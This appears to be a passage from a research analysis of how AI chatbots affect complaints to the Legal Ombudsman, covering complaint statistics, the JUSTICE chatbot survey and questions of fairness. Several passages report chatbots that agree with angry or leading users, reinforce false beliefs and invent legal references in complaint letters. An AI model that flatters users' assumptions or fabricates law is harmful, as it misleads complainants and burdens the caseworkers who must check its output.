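LeO's figure is the highest, and part of the reason may be that AI has more chances to show up in a file than in a single letter. If each of five documents in a file had an independent 13% chance of showing signs of AI, half of all files would contain at least one such document. But somebody who uses AI once will probably use it again, so real documents aren't independent and this can't explain the whole difference. LeO's evidence is also more recent than that of the American studies, and AI use has grown quickly. The table therefore does not show that British legal clients are three times as inclined to use AI as American bank customers.

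### Does AI make complaints harder to resolve?

In the complaint files, LeO found that AI-assisted writing helped resolve disputes when it was clear and focused, but hid the main issues and prolonged disputes when it was long, legalistic or inaccurate. The wider research also found that AI helped people who needed translation and improved access for neurodivergent complainants. Harris reports similarly mixed effects at the Financial Ombudsman Service, where caseworkers have had to spend significant time checking the accuracy of AI-generated material.

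A chatbot could turn the flat buyer's old emails into a single page with the date of the purchase, the missing registration, the sale she now risks losing, and a request that the firm register her and pay her extra costs. LeO could put that to the firm almost as it stands. Given a vaguer prompt, the same chatbot might produce twelve pages that accuse the solicitor of fraud, cite rules that don't apply and demand that LeO strike him off, which it has no power to do. Her grievance is equally good either way, but somebody would have to read and check all twelve pages of the second version to find out what she wants.

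The Law Society, which represents solicitors, believes that AI-assisted complaints are longer, obscure clients' genuine concerns and may be less suitable for early resolution, according to Legal Futures' *New approach to client complaints may be needed in age of AI*. The Law Society describes its evidence as anecdotal, and its members have to answer these complaints, so they are more likely to remember long letters than short ones. If long complaints do make early resolution less likely, they are expensive, because LeO spends about four times as much on an investigation as on an early resolution.

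Besides saying that AI can help or hinder, LeO identified "a possible relationship" between heavier AI use and a more harmful effect on resolving complaints. LeO is right to hedge, because this is a correlation in a small number of files. Suppose 51 files showed AI use, and LeO split them into 25 heavy users and 26 light users. If AI had hindered resolution in 60% of the heavy group and 40% of the light group, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in seven by chance if the level of AI use made no difference.

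There are also several ways to get this correlation without AI making anything worse:

- **Complicated disputes.** A client with a tangled case has more to explain and more reason to ask for help, and her case would be slow to resolve anyway. LeO settles 64% of conveyancing complaints by early resolution but only 33% of family law complaints. If family clients also used AI more heavily, heavy use would go with difficult cases even if it had no effect.
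- **Long disputes.** The longer a case runs, the more emails the client sends and the more chances AI has to appear. The delay would then be causing the AI use.
- **Bitter disputes.** Someone who no longer trusts anything the firm says may use AI to contest every sentence, and she would have been hard to satisfy without it.
- **The signs themselves.** If reviewers recognise AI by its false legal references and missing requests, they will find it mostly in complaints that are hard to resolve.

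Bitterness is difficult to control for because AI may also cause it. LeO warns that AI can reinforce people's assumptions, and a chatbot that keeps agreeing with an angry client could make her angrier. *Family law AI tools "could make conflict worse"* (Hilborne, 2026) covers a report warning that litigants' use of AI could undermine efforts to calm disputes in the family courts. Researchers who compared only equally bitter clients might therefore miss some of the harm they were trying to measure.

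LeO could rule out some of these explanations with the files it already has. It could check whether the relationship appears within the 100 conveyancing files, where the area of law is roughly constant. It could also look for AI use only in the client's first letter to the firm, written before the dispute could become long or bitter, and then see how long each case took. This would ensure that the AI use it measured came before any delay, but it would not account for differences between clients.

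The American evidence on outcomes is mixed. In the CFPB data, Shin and colleagues found that companies gave some kind of relief, such as a refund or a corrected record, in 49.3% of likely-AI complaints and 39.9% of likely-human ones. People who use AI may differ from people who don't, so the researchers used two facts about each complainant's postal area that predicted AI use, which were how many households had internet access and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. Assuming these facts affect a company's response only through AI use, they estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points. Neither fact predicted relief before ChatGPT, which supports the assumption but doesn't rule out that AI later drew a different group of people from those areas into complaining.

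Shin and colleagues also found that people who used AI would have been slightly less likely than non-users to get relief without it. If LeO's complainants are similar, the heaviest AI users may have started with harder cases, in which case the correlation in LeO's files would make AI look worse than it is.

In three follow-up experiments, a total of 1,010 people rated how likely they would be to compensate the writers of real complaints. ChatGPT had edited some of the complaints without changing the facts. On a seven-point scale, editing raised the ratings by 0.31 among ordinary participants and 0.32 among people who had worked in finance. In the third experiment, where the edited complaints were no longer than the originals, the gain was 0.17. So better presentation can help by itself. But the researchers kept the facts fixed, which excluded the invented law that causes trouble in LeO's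 files, and no participant had to deal with a 200-page reply.

Polished writing was less successful in court. Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per thousand words against 4.4 for other recent complaints, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. More of them also ended before the defendant had answered. Their win rate was no higher either, although very few cases of either kind reached a judgment. These are associations too, and AI may have enabled more people with weak claims to sue. Habitual litigants are a less likely explanation, because 79% of the complaints with signs of AI came from people who had not appeared in the data before, compared with 70% of the others.

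The two sets of results are compatible. A bank's complaints team has discretion and may respond well to a clear account, while a judge must decide whether the facts support a legal claim, and extra citations can't make up for missing facts. LeO's early resolution team is more like the bank's, since it looks for an outcome both sides will accept. AI drafting probably helps there when it makes the complaint clearer and hurts when it adds accusations and legal points that someone has to check. Whether the harm outweighs the help across LeO's caseload is still unknown.

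### The people who leave no file

Since people who gave up on complaining have no file, the 51% is compatible with AI discouraging complaints, encouraging them or having no effect.

Suppose 1,000 clients would complain to LeO if AI did not exist. In one scenario, 510 of them use AI and it changes nobody's mind, so LeO receives 1,000 complaints, 51% of which involve AI. In a second, 700 of them use AI and it puts 388 of them off complaining, so LeO receives 612 complaints, and 51% involve AI. In a third, 300 of them use AI and it persuades 429 other people to complain, so LeO receives 1,429 complaints, and the share is still 51%.

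The files also leave out many of the cases where AI worked well. If a clear AI-drafted letter persuades a client's solicitor to apologise and refund £200, LeO never hears about it. A client whose AI-drafted letter led to a quarrel is more likely to reach LeO. LeO's reviewers therefore see a disproportionate share of AI's failures, which is another reason to be careful with the "possible relationship". Firms' own records of first-tier complaints would give a fairer picture of AI drafting, but they too would leave out clients who decided not to write.

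The three imaginary cases differ in the total number of complaints, which is 1,000, 612 or 1,429. To tell them apart, we would need to know how many people complained and estimate how many would have done so without AI.

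## Whether complaint numbers show an effect of AI

LeO received 14,259 new complaints in 2025/26, 37% more than the year before. Chatbot use was spreading at the same time, so the rise is the most obvious reason to think that AI makes people complain more, even if their survey answers suggest otherwise.

The Legal Ombudsman's full annual data shows an increase of 3,812 on the previous year's 10,447, which makes a total of 14,259. The news release announcing the figures gives the total as 14,529, almost certainly a typo that swapped two digits.

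### LeO's totals and forecasts

| Year | New complaints received | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020/21 | 7,316 | |
| 2021/22 | 9,425 | +29% |
| 2022/23 | 9,591 | +2% |
| 2023/24 | 9,671 | +1% |
| 2024/25 | 10,447 | +8% |
| 2025/26 | 14,259 | +37% |
| 2026/27 (forecast) | 17,675 | +24% |
| 2027/28 (forecast) | 21,210 | +20% |

The past totals come from the Office for Legal Complaints' *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). It notes that in 2024/25 LeO introduced a counting method that includes complaint forms sent by post. This makes comparisons with earlier years slightly uncertain, but it should not affect the 37%.

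ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but complaints to LeO hardly grew that year or the next. The 29% rise came in the year to March 2022, which ended eight months before ChatGPT's release. Complaints can therefore rise that much in a year for reasons other than chatbots.

Growth sped up during 2025/26.

| Quarter | Received | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 3,068 | 1,730 |
| July to September 2025 | 3,305 | 1,746 |
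| October to December 2025 | 3,496 | 1,822 |
| January to March 2026 | about 4,390 | about 3,114 |

The accepted figures for the first three quarters come from the Legal Ombudsman's *2025/26 quarter 1 complaints data*, *2025/26 quarter 2 complaints data* and *2025/26 quarter 3 complaints data* (2026). The last row is the annual total minus those three quarters, and is approximate because the quarterly figures were provisional. The Office for Legal Complaints counted 2,268 more complaints in the first nine months of 2025/26 than a year earlier, a rise of 30%. That leaves about 2,850 of the 2024/25 complaints for January to March 2025, so the final quarter of 2025/26 was up by roughly 54%.

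LeO had planned for between 12,272 and 14,112 complaints in 2025/26, but the total exceeded that range. In March 2026 the Office for Legal Complaints' *OLC submission on BAC 1* (2026) forecast 17,675 for the following year. Rose reports that the budget proposals of November 2026 still forecast 21,210 in 2027/28, while LeO's capacity should reach only about 15,500 a year. LeO expects to have 12,260 complaints in its queues at the end of March 2027 and 15,169 a year later.

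These forecasts are not evidence about AI, because LeO made them mostly by extending recent trends. It also assumed that its own advice to law firms would take 5% off the growth rate in 2026/27. If the rise in 2025/26 had a temporary cause, the forecasts will be too high.

### Complaints elsewhere

Complaints have risen at other bodies as well as LeO, so the cause may not be specific to the legal profession. Martin Rosenbaum's *Generative complaints* has the widest set of figures. He used freedom of information requests to get three years of monthly figures from a dozen bodies, including LeO and the ombudsmen for housing, pensions, local government and the health service. The monthly numbers fluctuate, but he found a broad upward trend. The number of freedom of information requests to central government had also risen.

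Rosenbaum thinks AI is probably one cause, but he calls the evidence "circumstantial and anecdotal". None of the bodies seemed to have formally analysed the role of AI. He had heard people in the sector blame it, and when he tried some popular chatbots, they explained where to complain and offered to draft the letter. He argues that people do more of something when it gets easier. That is sensible, but it leaves out the people a chatbot talks out of complaining.

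The Property Ombudsman, which handles disputes with estate and letting agents, received over 50% more complaints in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2024. In *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*, Loc (2026) attributes the rise to greater awareness of consumer rights, housing reform and AI, but doesn't say how much each contributed. The evidence for AI's role is that more submissions look professional, cite legislation and come with a lot of correspondence. This is good evidence that people use AI to write complaints, but those people might have complained anyway. LeO's complaints rose by 47% over the same two years, so the two bodies saw similar increases.

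The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which deals with misconduct and competence, received 4,038 reports about solicitors' competence in 2025, up 48% from 2,720 in 2024. In *Big spike in competence-related complaints to the SRA*, Hilborne (2026) does not report the regulator attributing the rise to AI. He says competence made up 23% of all reports in both years, so other reports must also have risen by about half. A sudden decline in solicitors' competence is therefore an unlikely explanation. People seem to have become readier to report solicitors in general, or to have had more to report.

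The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, also saw a sharp rise. According to Legal Futures' *Legal Ombudsman receives record number of complaints* (2026), neither regulator could identify the reason, nor could LeO.

By contrast, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) received fewer complaints in total, with 53,600 between April and June 2026, down from 68,000 a year earlier. But representatives, such as claims management companies and relatives, brought 30,800 of the earlier complaints and only 5,500 of the later ones. Subtracting these shows that complaints people brought themselves rose by 29%, from 37,200 to 48,100.

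That looks like the other bodies' experience, and people complaining without help are the ones most likely to turn to a chatbot. But there is another explanation. The Independent reports that the service had recently begun charging professional representatives who bring more than ten complaints a year, so some people who would have used a claims company before may now be complaining directly. The fall in the total mostly reflects a drop in disputes about car finance, so it isn't evidence against an AI effect either. Harris saw a clear rise in AI drafting at the service but did not claim that AI had increased complaint numbers. The service expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28, according to Professional Adviser's *FOS expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28* (2026), about 27% above its pace in spring 2026.

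### How strong is the case for AI?

The best argument that AI is raising complaint numbers is that the increase extends well beyond legal services. Badly run law firms would not cause more people to complain about councils or letting agents, or to make freedom of information requests, which don't depend on bad service. A tool that makes formal letters easier to write would increase all of these at once. So would a general change in attitudes, or the rising cost of living, which gives people more reason to pursue a few hundred pounds.

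The timing is less convincing. It fits if people took a couple of years to start using chatbots for serious personal business. But in the American financial complaints that Liang and colleagues studied, the share of AI text had already reached 15% by August 2023, and LeO's complaints were flat that year. British legal clients may have been slower to use chatbots, or chatbots may have had to improve before they were useful for legal complaints. Both are plausible, but the AI explanation is hard to disprove if it allows for any delay.

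One detail in LeO's statistics is slightly stronger evidence for an effect of AI. Contacts to LeO, which presumably include repeated calls and emails from the same person, rose by only 2% in 2025/26 and were lower than two years before. LeO received one new complaint for every 13 contacts in 2023/24 and one for every eight in 2025/26. We'd expect this if people had stopped ringing LeO to ask how to complain, asked a chatbot instead and sent in a finished form. But LeO also streamlined its online complaint form during the year, partly to reduce follow-up contacts, and that could have had the same effect.

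The file review also helps to show how much AI could have added. If 51% of all complaints received in 2025/26 showed signs of AI, as the reviewed files did, then about 7,270 would show signs of AI and 6,990 would not. LeO received 9,425 complaints in 2021/22, the last full year before ChatGPT, so complaints without signs of AI would have fallen by about a quarter. The simplest explanation is that many people who would have written their own complaint now get AI to write it. Even if AI caused the entire increase of 4,834 since 2021/22, around 2,400 AI-assisted complaints would have replaced ones written without AI.

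### Other causes of the rise

The main difficulty with explaining LeO's increase by AI alone is that most of it came from conveyancing. LeO accepted 8,412 complaints in 2025/26, 1,209 more than the year before, and conveyancing accounted for 886 (73%) of the increase. Accepted conveyancing complaints rose by 41%, while those in all other areas of law together rose by about 6%.

Family law complaints rose by only 2%. If AI were the main cause, we would expect a larger rise, because a divorcing client can use a chatbot as easily as a house buyer can. Complaints about property matters other than residential conveyancing fell by 13%, and criminal law complaints also fell. House buyers may use AI more because they tend to be younger than people dealing with a relative's estate, for example, but the difference in AI use would have to be very large to turn 6% into 41%.

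The Legal Ombudsman blames delays, poor communication and problems with registration after completion. Our flat buyer had the last of these problems. The Ombudsman found poor service in 78% of the conveyancing complaints it assessed. Legal Futures' *Big spike in conveyancing complaints to Legal Ombudsman* reports that the Ombudsman recognised the pressure on conveyancers, who often work for fixed fees with high caseloads and have limited control over how fast other parties act.

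A tax change may have made this worse. On 1 April 2025 the price at which most home buyers in England start to pay stamp duty fell from £250,000 to £125,000, and many buyers rushed to complete before then. Conveyancers trying to meet the deadline had less time to answer emails and probably put off some registration work. Since firms have eight weeks to answer a complaint, the unhappy clients would have started to reach LeO in the summer. An earlier stamp duty holiday, in 2020 and 2021, also came shortly before a jump in LeO's complaints. But complaints caused by a single rush should rise and then fall, whereas LeO's complaints grew fastest in January to March 2026, so stamp duty is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

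LeO's preferred explanation is poor service and poor complaint handling by firms, and Rose reports that LeO still regards poor service as the ultimate driver of demand after its research on AI. The 72% rate of poor service in investigated complaints shows that clients have a lot to complain about, but poor service would explain the 37% rise in complaints only if service had got worse. LeO gives figures for both years on complaint handling, and the share of investigated complaints that the firm had handled unreasonably fell from 49% to 46%.

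That fall isn't conclusive either. Because of the long wait for an investigator, the findings published for 2025/26 largely concern complaints that arrived before the surge or early in it. We won't know whether the extra complaints are as well founded as the earlier ones until LeO has investigated them. Complainants raised poor complaint handling 990 times in 2025/26, up 84% from 539. Firms may have been ignoring more complaints, or clients may have learned from chatbots that they could complain about this too.

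Housing reform probably explains more of the rise in complaints at The Property Ombudsman than at LeO, where landlord and tenant complaints rose by just 6% in 2025/26. The Renters' Rights Act abolished "no-fault" evictions in England from 1 May 2026, and tenants and landlords had been hearing about it for months before then.

Better signposting could matter more. A client whose solicitor's letter tells her that LeO exists and is free is more likely to complain to it. Changes to forms and websites can also affect complaint numbers, even without AI. Rosenbaum's chart for the Pensions Ombudsman has a sharp blip in mid-2023, when the online form was unavailable for a time and complaints surged once it returned. LeO's streamlined form may have led some people to finish complaints they would previously have abandoned halfway.

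LeO also expects disputes about car finance claims to bring in more complaints, including some from people who did not know they had signed up with a law firm. It received nine responses when it consulted on its 2026/27 plans, according to its *Summary of consultation responses*. Respondents mentioned regulatory changes, economic pressures and delays as well as AI. Nobody has worked out how much each of these contributed, and several probably reinforce one another. For instance, a buyer might be unhappy about a late registration and then learn from a chatbot where to complain.

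### Received and accepted complaints

Received complaints rose by 37% in 2025/26, but accepted complaints rose by only 16%. These figures alone don't show that AI caused the difference. AI may be leading more people to bring complaints that LeO has to turn away, because they have skipped the firm's own procedure or want something LeO can't provide.

The gap could also be due to a backlog. A senior ombudsman has to assess each complaint before LeO accepts it, and the received total includes complaints still waiting for that assessment. When complaints are rising quickly, accepted complaints will lag behind even if their quality has not changed.

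In 2024/25 LeO accepted 69 complaints for every 100 it received. By a rough calculation, it would have accepted about 9,830 in 2025/26 at the same rate if it had assessed every complaint on arrival. If each one had waited three months, it would have accepted about 8,770, because complaints from the busy final quarter would not have counted until the following year. LeO actually accepted 8,412, so a three-month delay could explain a large part of the shortfall from 9,830.

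The quarterly figures support the same conclusion. Between the last two quarters of the year, complaints received rose by about 25%, but complaints accepted rose by about 70%. LeO probably worked through its backlog faster, since the quality of complaints can't have improved that much in three months. The annual report also mentions a particularly strong final quarter after changes to early resolution.

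The backlog also weakens the argument from conveyancing. LeO's breakdown by area of law covers only accepted complaints, so nobody outside LeO can tell whether the thousands of other complaints were also mostly about conveyancing. If they were spread evenly across areas of law, the rise would be broader than it looks, and AI would be a more plausible cause. LeO could resolve this by publishing how many complaints it refused each year, for what reasons, and how many were still waiting on 31 March.

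### Putting people off while complaints rise

Suppose 1,000 people are considering a complaint, and 200 of them ask AI whether to make it. If they answer like the people in the Ipsos survey, 94 will say it influenced them not to complain and 64 will say it influenced them to go ahead. If all 158 are right that AI changed their minds, its advice has reduced the number of complaints by 30.

Now suppose that 40 of the other 800 people had decided to complain but would never have got round to writing the letter. AI writes it for them, and they send it. The total is then 10 higher than without AI, even though AI's advice put off more people than it encouraged.

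The loss of 30 complaints assumes that everyone correctly reported what changed their mind. If AI really swayed only the 94 who said it put them off, its overall effect, including the 40 extra letters, would be 54 fewer complaints. If it swayed only the 64 who said it encouraged them, there would be 104 more.

If 500 of the 1,000 would have complained without AI, however, an extra 10 complaints is a rise of 2%, far below LeO's 37%. To reach 37%, help with drafting and procedure would have to bring in about 215 people instead of 40, which is more than two-fifths of those who would otherwise have given up.

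AI could affect LeO's numbers more than complaints in general, because LeO sees only the small group who stay unhappy after complaining to the firm. Suppose that without AI, 500 people complain to their firms and 50 (10%) go on to LeO. If AI's advice reduces the 500 to 470, but AI also tells people about LeO and helps with the form so that 15% go on, LeO receives about 70 complaints. That is a rise of 40%, even though fewer people complained to their firms. The Legal Services Consumer Panel's 2026 survey found a fall in formal complaints to law firms, which fits this pattern but may be a coincidence because the survey included so few dissatisfied clients.

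LeO's report casts doubt on a linear link between AI use and complaints, in which every additional thousand AI users would bring in the same number of extra complaints. In the first example, that link no longer holds once the mix of uses changes. If the number of people asking for advice doubled to 400 and the number needing help with a letter stayed at 40, AI would reduce complaints by 20 instead of adding 10, even though more people would be using it.

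People who start using AI later may also differ from those who use it now. In the Ipsos survey, 70% of under-35s who had made or considered a complaint used AI, compared with 16% of over-55s, so much of the future growth will have to come from older people. They may ask different questions or be harder to put off. LeO's growing queue could also matter, since a chatbot with information about a year-long wait may be more likely to advise against complaining.

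LeO is right that the link between AI use and complaint numbers need not be linear, but its survey can't show what the link is. Ipsos asked people once, at one level of AI use, and a single point is compatible with a straight line, a curve or no relationship. A curve could also bend upwards, with each new group of users adding more complaints than the last. To find out, LeO would need to repeat its file review every few months and count the complaints with and without signs of AI in each area of law. If conveyancing complaints without any sign of AI had also risen sharply since 2024, for example, that would suggest that problems with the conveyancers' work, rather than AI, were behind the rise.

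## Who asks a chatbot about a lawyer, and what they ask

LeO asked people whether AI had influenced them, but it doesn't know what they typed or what the AI replied. The best evidence of what people ask comes from JUSTICE, a legal charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group on administrative justice. They surveyed people with recent legal problems and invited those who had used a chatbot to share the conversations.

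### The JUSTICE study

JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes a survey of 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and used quotas to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. 1,428 respondents reported a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those (16.3%) had used an AI chatbot for "help, information, or advice" about it. Seventy-seven of the 233 shared anonymised conversations, as screenshots or pasted text.

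Only 6% of the chatbot users relied on a chatbot alone, which is about 14 people, or 1% of everyone with a dispute. The average chatbot user drew on 3.7 sources of help, such as relatives, search engines and government websites, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. Even if the chatbot counts as one of the 3.7, users had more help from elsewhere than non-users did. This makes LeO's survey harder to interpret, because someone who says AI influenced her not to complain may have heard the same advice from her sister.

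Chatbot users were less likely than other people to have sought a solicitor's advice (33.9% against 44.6%), but this doesn't necessarily mean chatbots are replacing solicitors. Chatbot users tend to be younger and may have more disputes about things like rental deposits, which few people would pay a solicitor to handle. They were somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice or a legal advice helpline, so they don't seem to have been avoiding human advisers.

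### Questions, letters and reassurance

People most often asked directly about their rights and options. The Law Gazette quotes one who wanted help with "a disputed parking fine" and another who asked how to address the magistrates. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) lists more examples, including a tenant whose landlord was claiming the whole deposit and a driver whose electric car had failed within months. Several people asked for answers without legal jargon. One pasted in an email from their lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language".

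Drafting was also among the most frequent uses. Many people asked for improvements to a text they had already written, and others wanted a complaint letter, refund request or formal warning written from scratch. Some wanted a complaint to be "more impactful", but others wanted to sound friendlier and less confrontational. A softened letter is less likely to start a quarrel and would probably show few of the signs of AI that LeO's reviewers looked for. LeO's files may therefore under-represent this use.

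People also asked for comfort. They told chatbots that they were frightened of going to court or felt "lost and powerless", and some asked whether emotional support was available. These requests can turn into requests to assess a legal problem. One participant described a possible medical negligence claim and asked whether the chatbot agreed with their assessment. A question like that encourages the chatbot to agree, and JUSTICE points to evidence that chatbots trained to be friendly make more mistakes and reinforce false beliefs.

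### Second opinions on solicitors

Some people who already had a lawyer used a chatbot to check the lawyer's work. JUSTICE describes this as a second opinion on whether the solicitor's conduct was reasonable "or might ground a complaint". Hilborne (2026) quotes two conveyancing clients in *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support*. One found it "very unprofessional" that her solicitor had checked a building's height on Google Maps. The other questioned whether a conveyancer should have called for the mortgage money "without my consent".

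Neither question has an obvious answer. A building's height can matter a great deal to a buyer in England, because the Building Safety Act 2022 protects many leaseholders from the cost of fixing fire-safety defects, but only in buildings at least 11 metres or five storeys high. If that was why the solicitor needed the height, using Google Maps would be good enough for a tower block but careless for a building close to the threshold. A chatbot can't judge this unless the client mentions the height or the chatbot asks for it.

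The mortgage question also depends on facts the client might leave out. A buyer's conveyancer normally asks the lender to release the loan shortly before completion, the day the sale goes through, so the request may have been routine. But if the client had not agreed a completion date, they might have paid interest on money they could not yet use. A careful adviser would ask about the date and then the cost, since LeO can dismiss a complaint if the harm was trivial.

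Both clients had noticed something wrong and found someone to blame, but had not necessarily decided to complain. Such conversations therefore give the closest available view of how possible complaints are sorted before they are made. LeO's survey relies on people's memories, and its files cover only people who complained. A saved conversation records what the client wrote at the time, whether or not she went on to complain. It also shows her omissions and leading questions, which a researcher's carefully written test prompt might not reproduce.

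Conveyancers see their own clients doing the same. A columnist in Today's Conveyancer writes that clients used to question their lawyers' opinions with the help of Google, and calls Google a poodle compared with the "Rottweiler" of the new "ChatGPT lawyer". But lawyers hear only from the clients who go on to challenge them, so if a chatbot persuades a client to drop the matter, her solicitor will probably never know she asked.

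### What 77 volunteered conversations can't tell us

Two-thirds of the chatbot users shared nothing, and JUSTICE acknowledges an "obvious selection effect" because people chose which conversations to share. Users might have held back conversations that were embarrassing or would identify their solicitor, or they might have deleted them.

JUSTICE does not say how many people shared a conversation about a lawyer's work. If eight did, the true proportion of chatbot users with such a conversation could be anywhere from 3% to 70%, depending on what the other 156 users had asked. The extremes are unlikely, but the conversations are much better evidence that people ask for second opinions than of how often they do.

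The number of conversations about lawyers must be fairly small. If people who had consulted a solicitor were as willing to share as everyone else, they supplied about 26 of the 77 sets of conversations, and only some of them would have questioned the solicitor's work. To distinguish the gap between 47% and 32% from chance, Ipsos needed about 131 people who had asked AI whether to complain. The JUSTICE conversations could not confirm or refute that gap even if every one ended in clear advice.

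The study covered only people who reported a legal dispute, so, like LeO's survey, it also leaves out clients whom a chatbot reassured before they had a grievance. These may be the clients whom chatbots most effectively deter from complaining.

JUSTICE leaves the quality of the chatbots' replies, and whether people acted on them, to future research. Its planned follow-up interviews with participants could at least show whether the client with the Google Maps problem complained, and why.

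### Why LeO found so much more AI use

JUSTICE's 16% is less than a third of the 54% in LeO's survey, and the samples are too large for chance to explain the difference. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 14% to 18% for JUSTICE and 50% to 58% for LeO.

Much of the difference probably comes from whom each percentage describes. LeO's 54% is a share of people who had made or considered a formal complaint. Many of them had a letter to write, a task chatbots do well. JUSTICE's 16% is a share of everyone with a legal dispute, including people who did nothing about it. The gap is much smaller among all the adults surveyed. About 12% in LeO's survey had used AI for a complaint, and 7% in JUSTICE's had used a chatbot for a dispute.

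The surveys also cover different periods. JUSTICE asked about the two years ending around January 2026, while LeO asked about only the past 12 months and published its results nine months after JUSTICE finished its survey. Some of the disputes in the JUSTICE survey therefore date from early 2024, when fewer people used chatbots. If use among people with disputes had risen steadily from 4% to 28% over those two years, the average would have been only 16%.

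The wording may also help to explain the gap. JUSTICE asked about chatbots, whereas Rose's account of LeO's survey refers to "an AI tool", which could include a writing assistant in an email program or the AI summary above a list of search results. JUSTICE used Prolific, and people who take paid surveys online are presumably more comfortable with technology than average. That would make JUSTICE's figure too high, so it doesn't help to explain the gap.

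LeO's figure is the better guide for someone considering a formal complaint in 2026, although most of its respondents were probably not complaining about lawyers. JUSTICE's figure is the better guide to legal problems in general.

Surveys that ask what people would do give different figures again. *Many consumers willing to ask AI instead of a solicitor* (Rose, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 people by the comparison website Uswitch, in which 39% would consider taking a legal question to AI instead of a solicitor. The main attractions were speed, round-the-clock availability and low cost, each named by just over 40%. Fewer people said they did not want to feel embarrassed or judged by a professional (21%), or did not trust professionals always to have their best interests at heart (18%). These last two reasons are likely to be stronger for clients who have fallen out with their solicitor.

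### Who is left out

In LeO's survey, 70% of under-35s who had made or considered a complaint used AI, compared with 16% of over-55s. Rose reports, without giving figures, that people with more education and higher incomes also used it more.

JUSTICE found a smaller difference by age. Among people with a recent legal problem, 26% of 18- to 24-year-olds had used a chatbot, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64. The gap may be smaller partly because the older group excludes people over 64, who probably use chatbots least. Recruiting online also leaves out people who rarely use the internet, many of whom are old. Legal problems were about equally common at every age, so a lower need for help doesn't explain why older people use chatbots less.

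Chatbot users in the JUSTICE study were also more likely to be men and to have a job. JUSTICE does not give the size of either difference, or say whether the employment difference remains after allowing for age. It might shrink considerably, since retired people are older and do not have jobs.

JUSTICE concludes that the "justice gap" may be widening for women, older people and the unemployed. That is a reasonable worry, but people who don't use a chatbot are not necessarily excluded. Nearly 45% of non-users in the study had sought a solicitor's advice. A retired accountant who prefers to ring a solicitor she has known for years would count as a non-user, as would someone much worse off, with no internet connection, little money and nobody to ask.

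Free human advice exists for people like that, but most of the public do not know how to reach independent advice organisations and only a quarter realise they are free (Rose, 2026, *"Widespread ignorance" of availability of free advice*). People who are good at finding help online can find both a chatbot and Citizens Advice, which may be why JUSTICE's chatbot users had so many other sources.

The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) suggests, more hopefully, that cheap, multilingual legal tools in plain language may reach people whom existing services miss and help them recognise that they have a legal problem. That claim is about what such tools could do, whereas JUSTICE measured who uses general chatbots now, so both could be right. But the JUSTICE results suggest that making a tool cheap and always available is not enough to reach the people with the least help.

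### Translation and neurodivergent complainants

LeO found evidence that AI helps people communicate by translating for them, and that it improves access for neurodivergent people, such as those with autism, ADHD or dyslexia. Harris, at the Financial Ombudsman Service, likewise writes that AI can help people organise their thoughts and overcome language and literacy barriers.

A client who reads little English may not realise that her solicitor's letter is the firm's final response and starts a six-month deadline for taking a complaint to the Legal Ombudsman. A chatbot can translate the letter and explain the deadline the same evening. A client with ADHD can type what happened in whatever order she remembers it and get back a dated list. One participant in the JUSTICE study, who had been contacted by a bailiff, asked for a script to use on the phone. An autistic client who finds such calls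 difficult might want the same before ringing her solicitor.

AI can also help earlier than LeO. LeO can adapt its process for people who contact it, but clients must first complain to the firm, and some will give up at that stage because they can't understand the letters or can't face writing one.

The people who gain most from this help may also be least able to check it. If a chatbot turns a client's Polish account into an English letter and adds an accusation of fraud, she may not notice, and the solicitor will respond as if she had made the accusation herself. She could ask for a translation back into Polish, but she would have to know the letter needed checking.

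The gains are probably real, since the help is so direct, but nobody has shown how large they are. Rose doesn't say how many people were helped, and Harris offers observations from casework. LeO could ask complainants whether they used AI for translation or because of a disability, and compare how many of them missed a deadline or dropped out with how many similar people did without it. That would still miss people who found the firm's own complaints procedure too difficult and never reached LeO.

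### Is AI making complaints fairer?

Younger, richer and better-educated people use AI most, so they get more of its help with complaining but are also the most exposed to being put off by it. Everyone else would fall further behind if AI only helped people complain, but its effect on fairness is less simple because it also deters them.

The table applies LeO's figures to 100 people in each age group who are considering a complaint. It assumes that half of AI users ask whether to complain, and that their answers split the same way at every age.

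| Out of 100 people considering a complaint | Under 35 | Over 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 70 | 16 |
| Ask it whether to complain (assumed) | 35 | 8 |
| Say it influenced them not to complain | 16 | 4 |
| Say it influenced them to complain | 11 | 3 |

If all these people are right about what changed their minds, AI's advice reduces the number of complaints by about five in the younger group, which uses AI more, and by about one in the older group. Help with drafting might still make the complaints the younger group does send more successful.

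This is bad for young people only if the complaints they abandon are good ones, and LeO's survey can't show whether they are. If so, young people have lost more redress than other groups, who have less access to AI.

It is also unclear whether AI puts off the same proportion of people at every age, and LeO's survey is too small to test this for older people. If overall AI use was 54% and people aged 35 to 55 used it no more than under-35s did, then over-55s were at most about 30% of those who had made or considered a complaint, or roughly 143 people. Of these, 16%, or 23, used AI, and fewer still will have asked it whether to complain.

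Young people may rely more on what a chatbot tells them. In the Uswitch survey, 40% of Gen Z had made a personal decision based solely on a chatbot's advice, compared with 18% of all respondents. Those decisions could be minor, and the JUSTICE study found that very few people with a legal dispute relied on a chatbot alone. But if young people also rely more on chatbots when deciding whether to complain, bad advice would harm them more than the table suggests.

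The quality of the help will also differ among users. One person in the JUSTICE study told the chatbot to act as a senior family law solicitor and give "tactical, procedural, and practical advice". Another described a boundary dispute and ended with "Talk to me about law". The first request is more likely to get a useful answer. JUSTICE also cites evidence that chatbots give their least accurate responses to the people who sound most vulnerable. If that is right, counting who uses AI will understate how unequal the benefits are.

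People who never use AI can also lose out. JUSTICE mentions anecdotal reports that legal advice organisations are struggling with the amount of AI-generated paperwork clients bring them, which leaves less time for people who arrive with only a question. LeO's investigators work through a single queue, so if AI makes some complaints longer and harder to resolve, a pensioner who wrote her own one-page letter will wait longer too.

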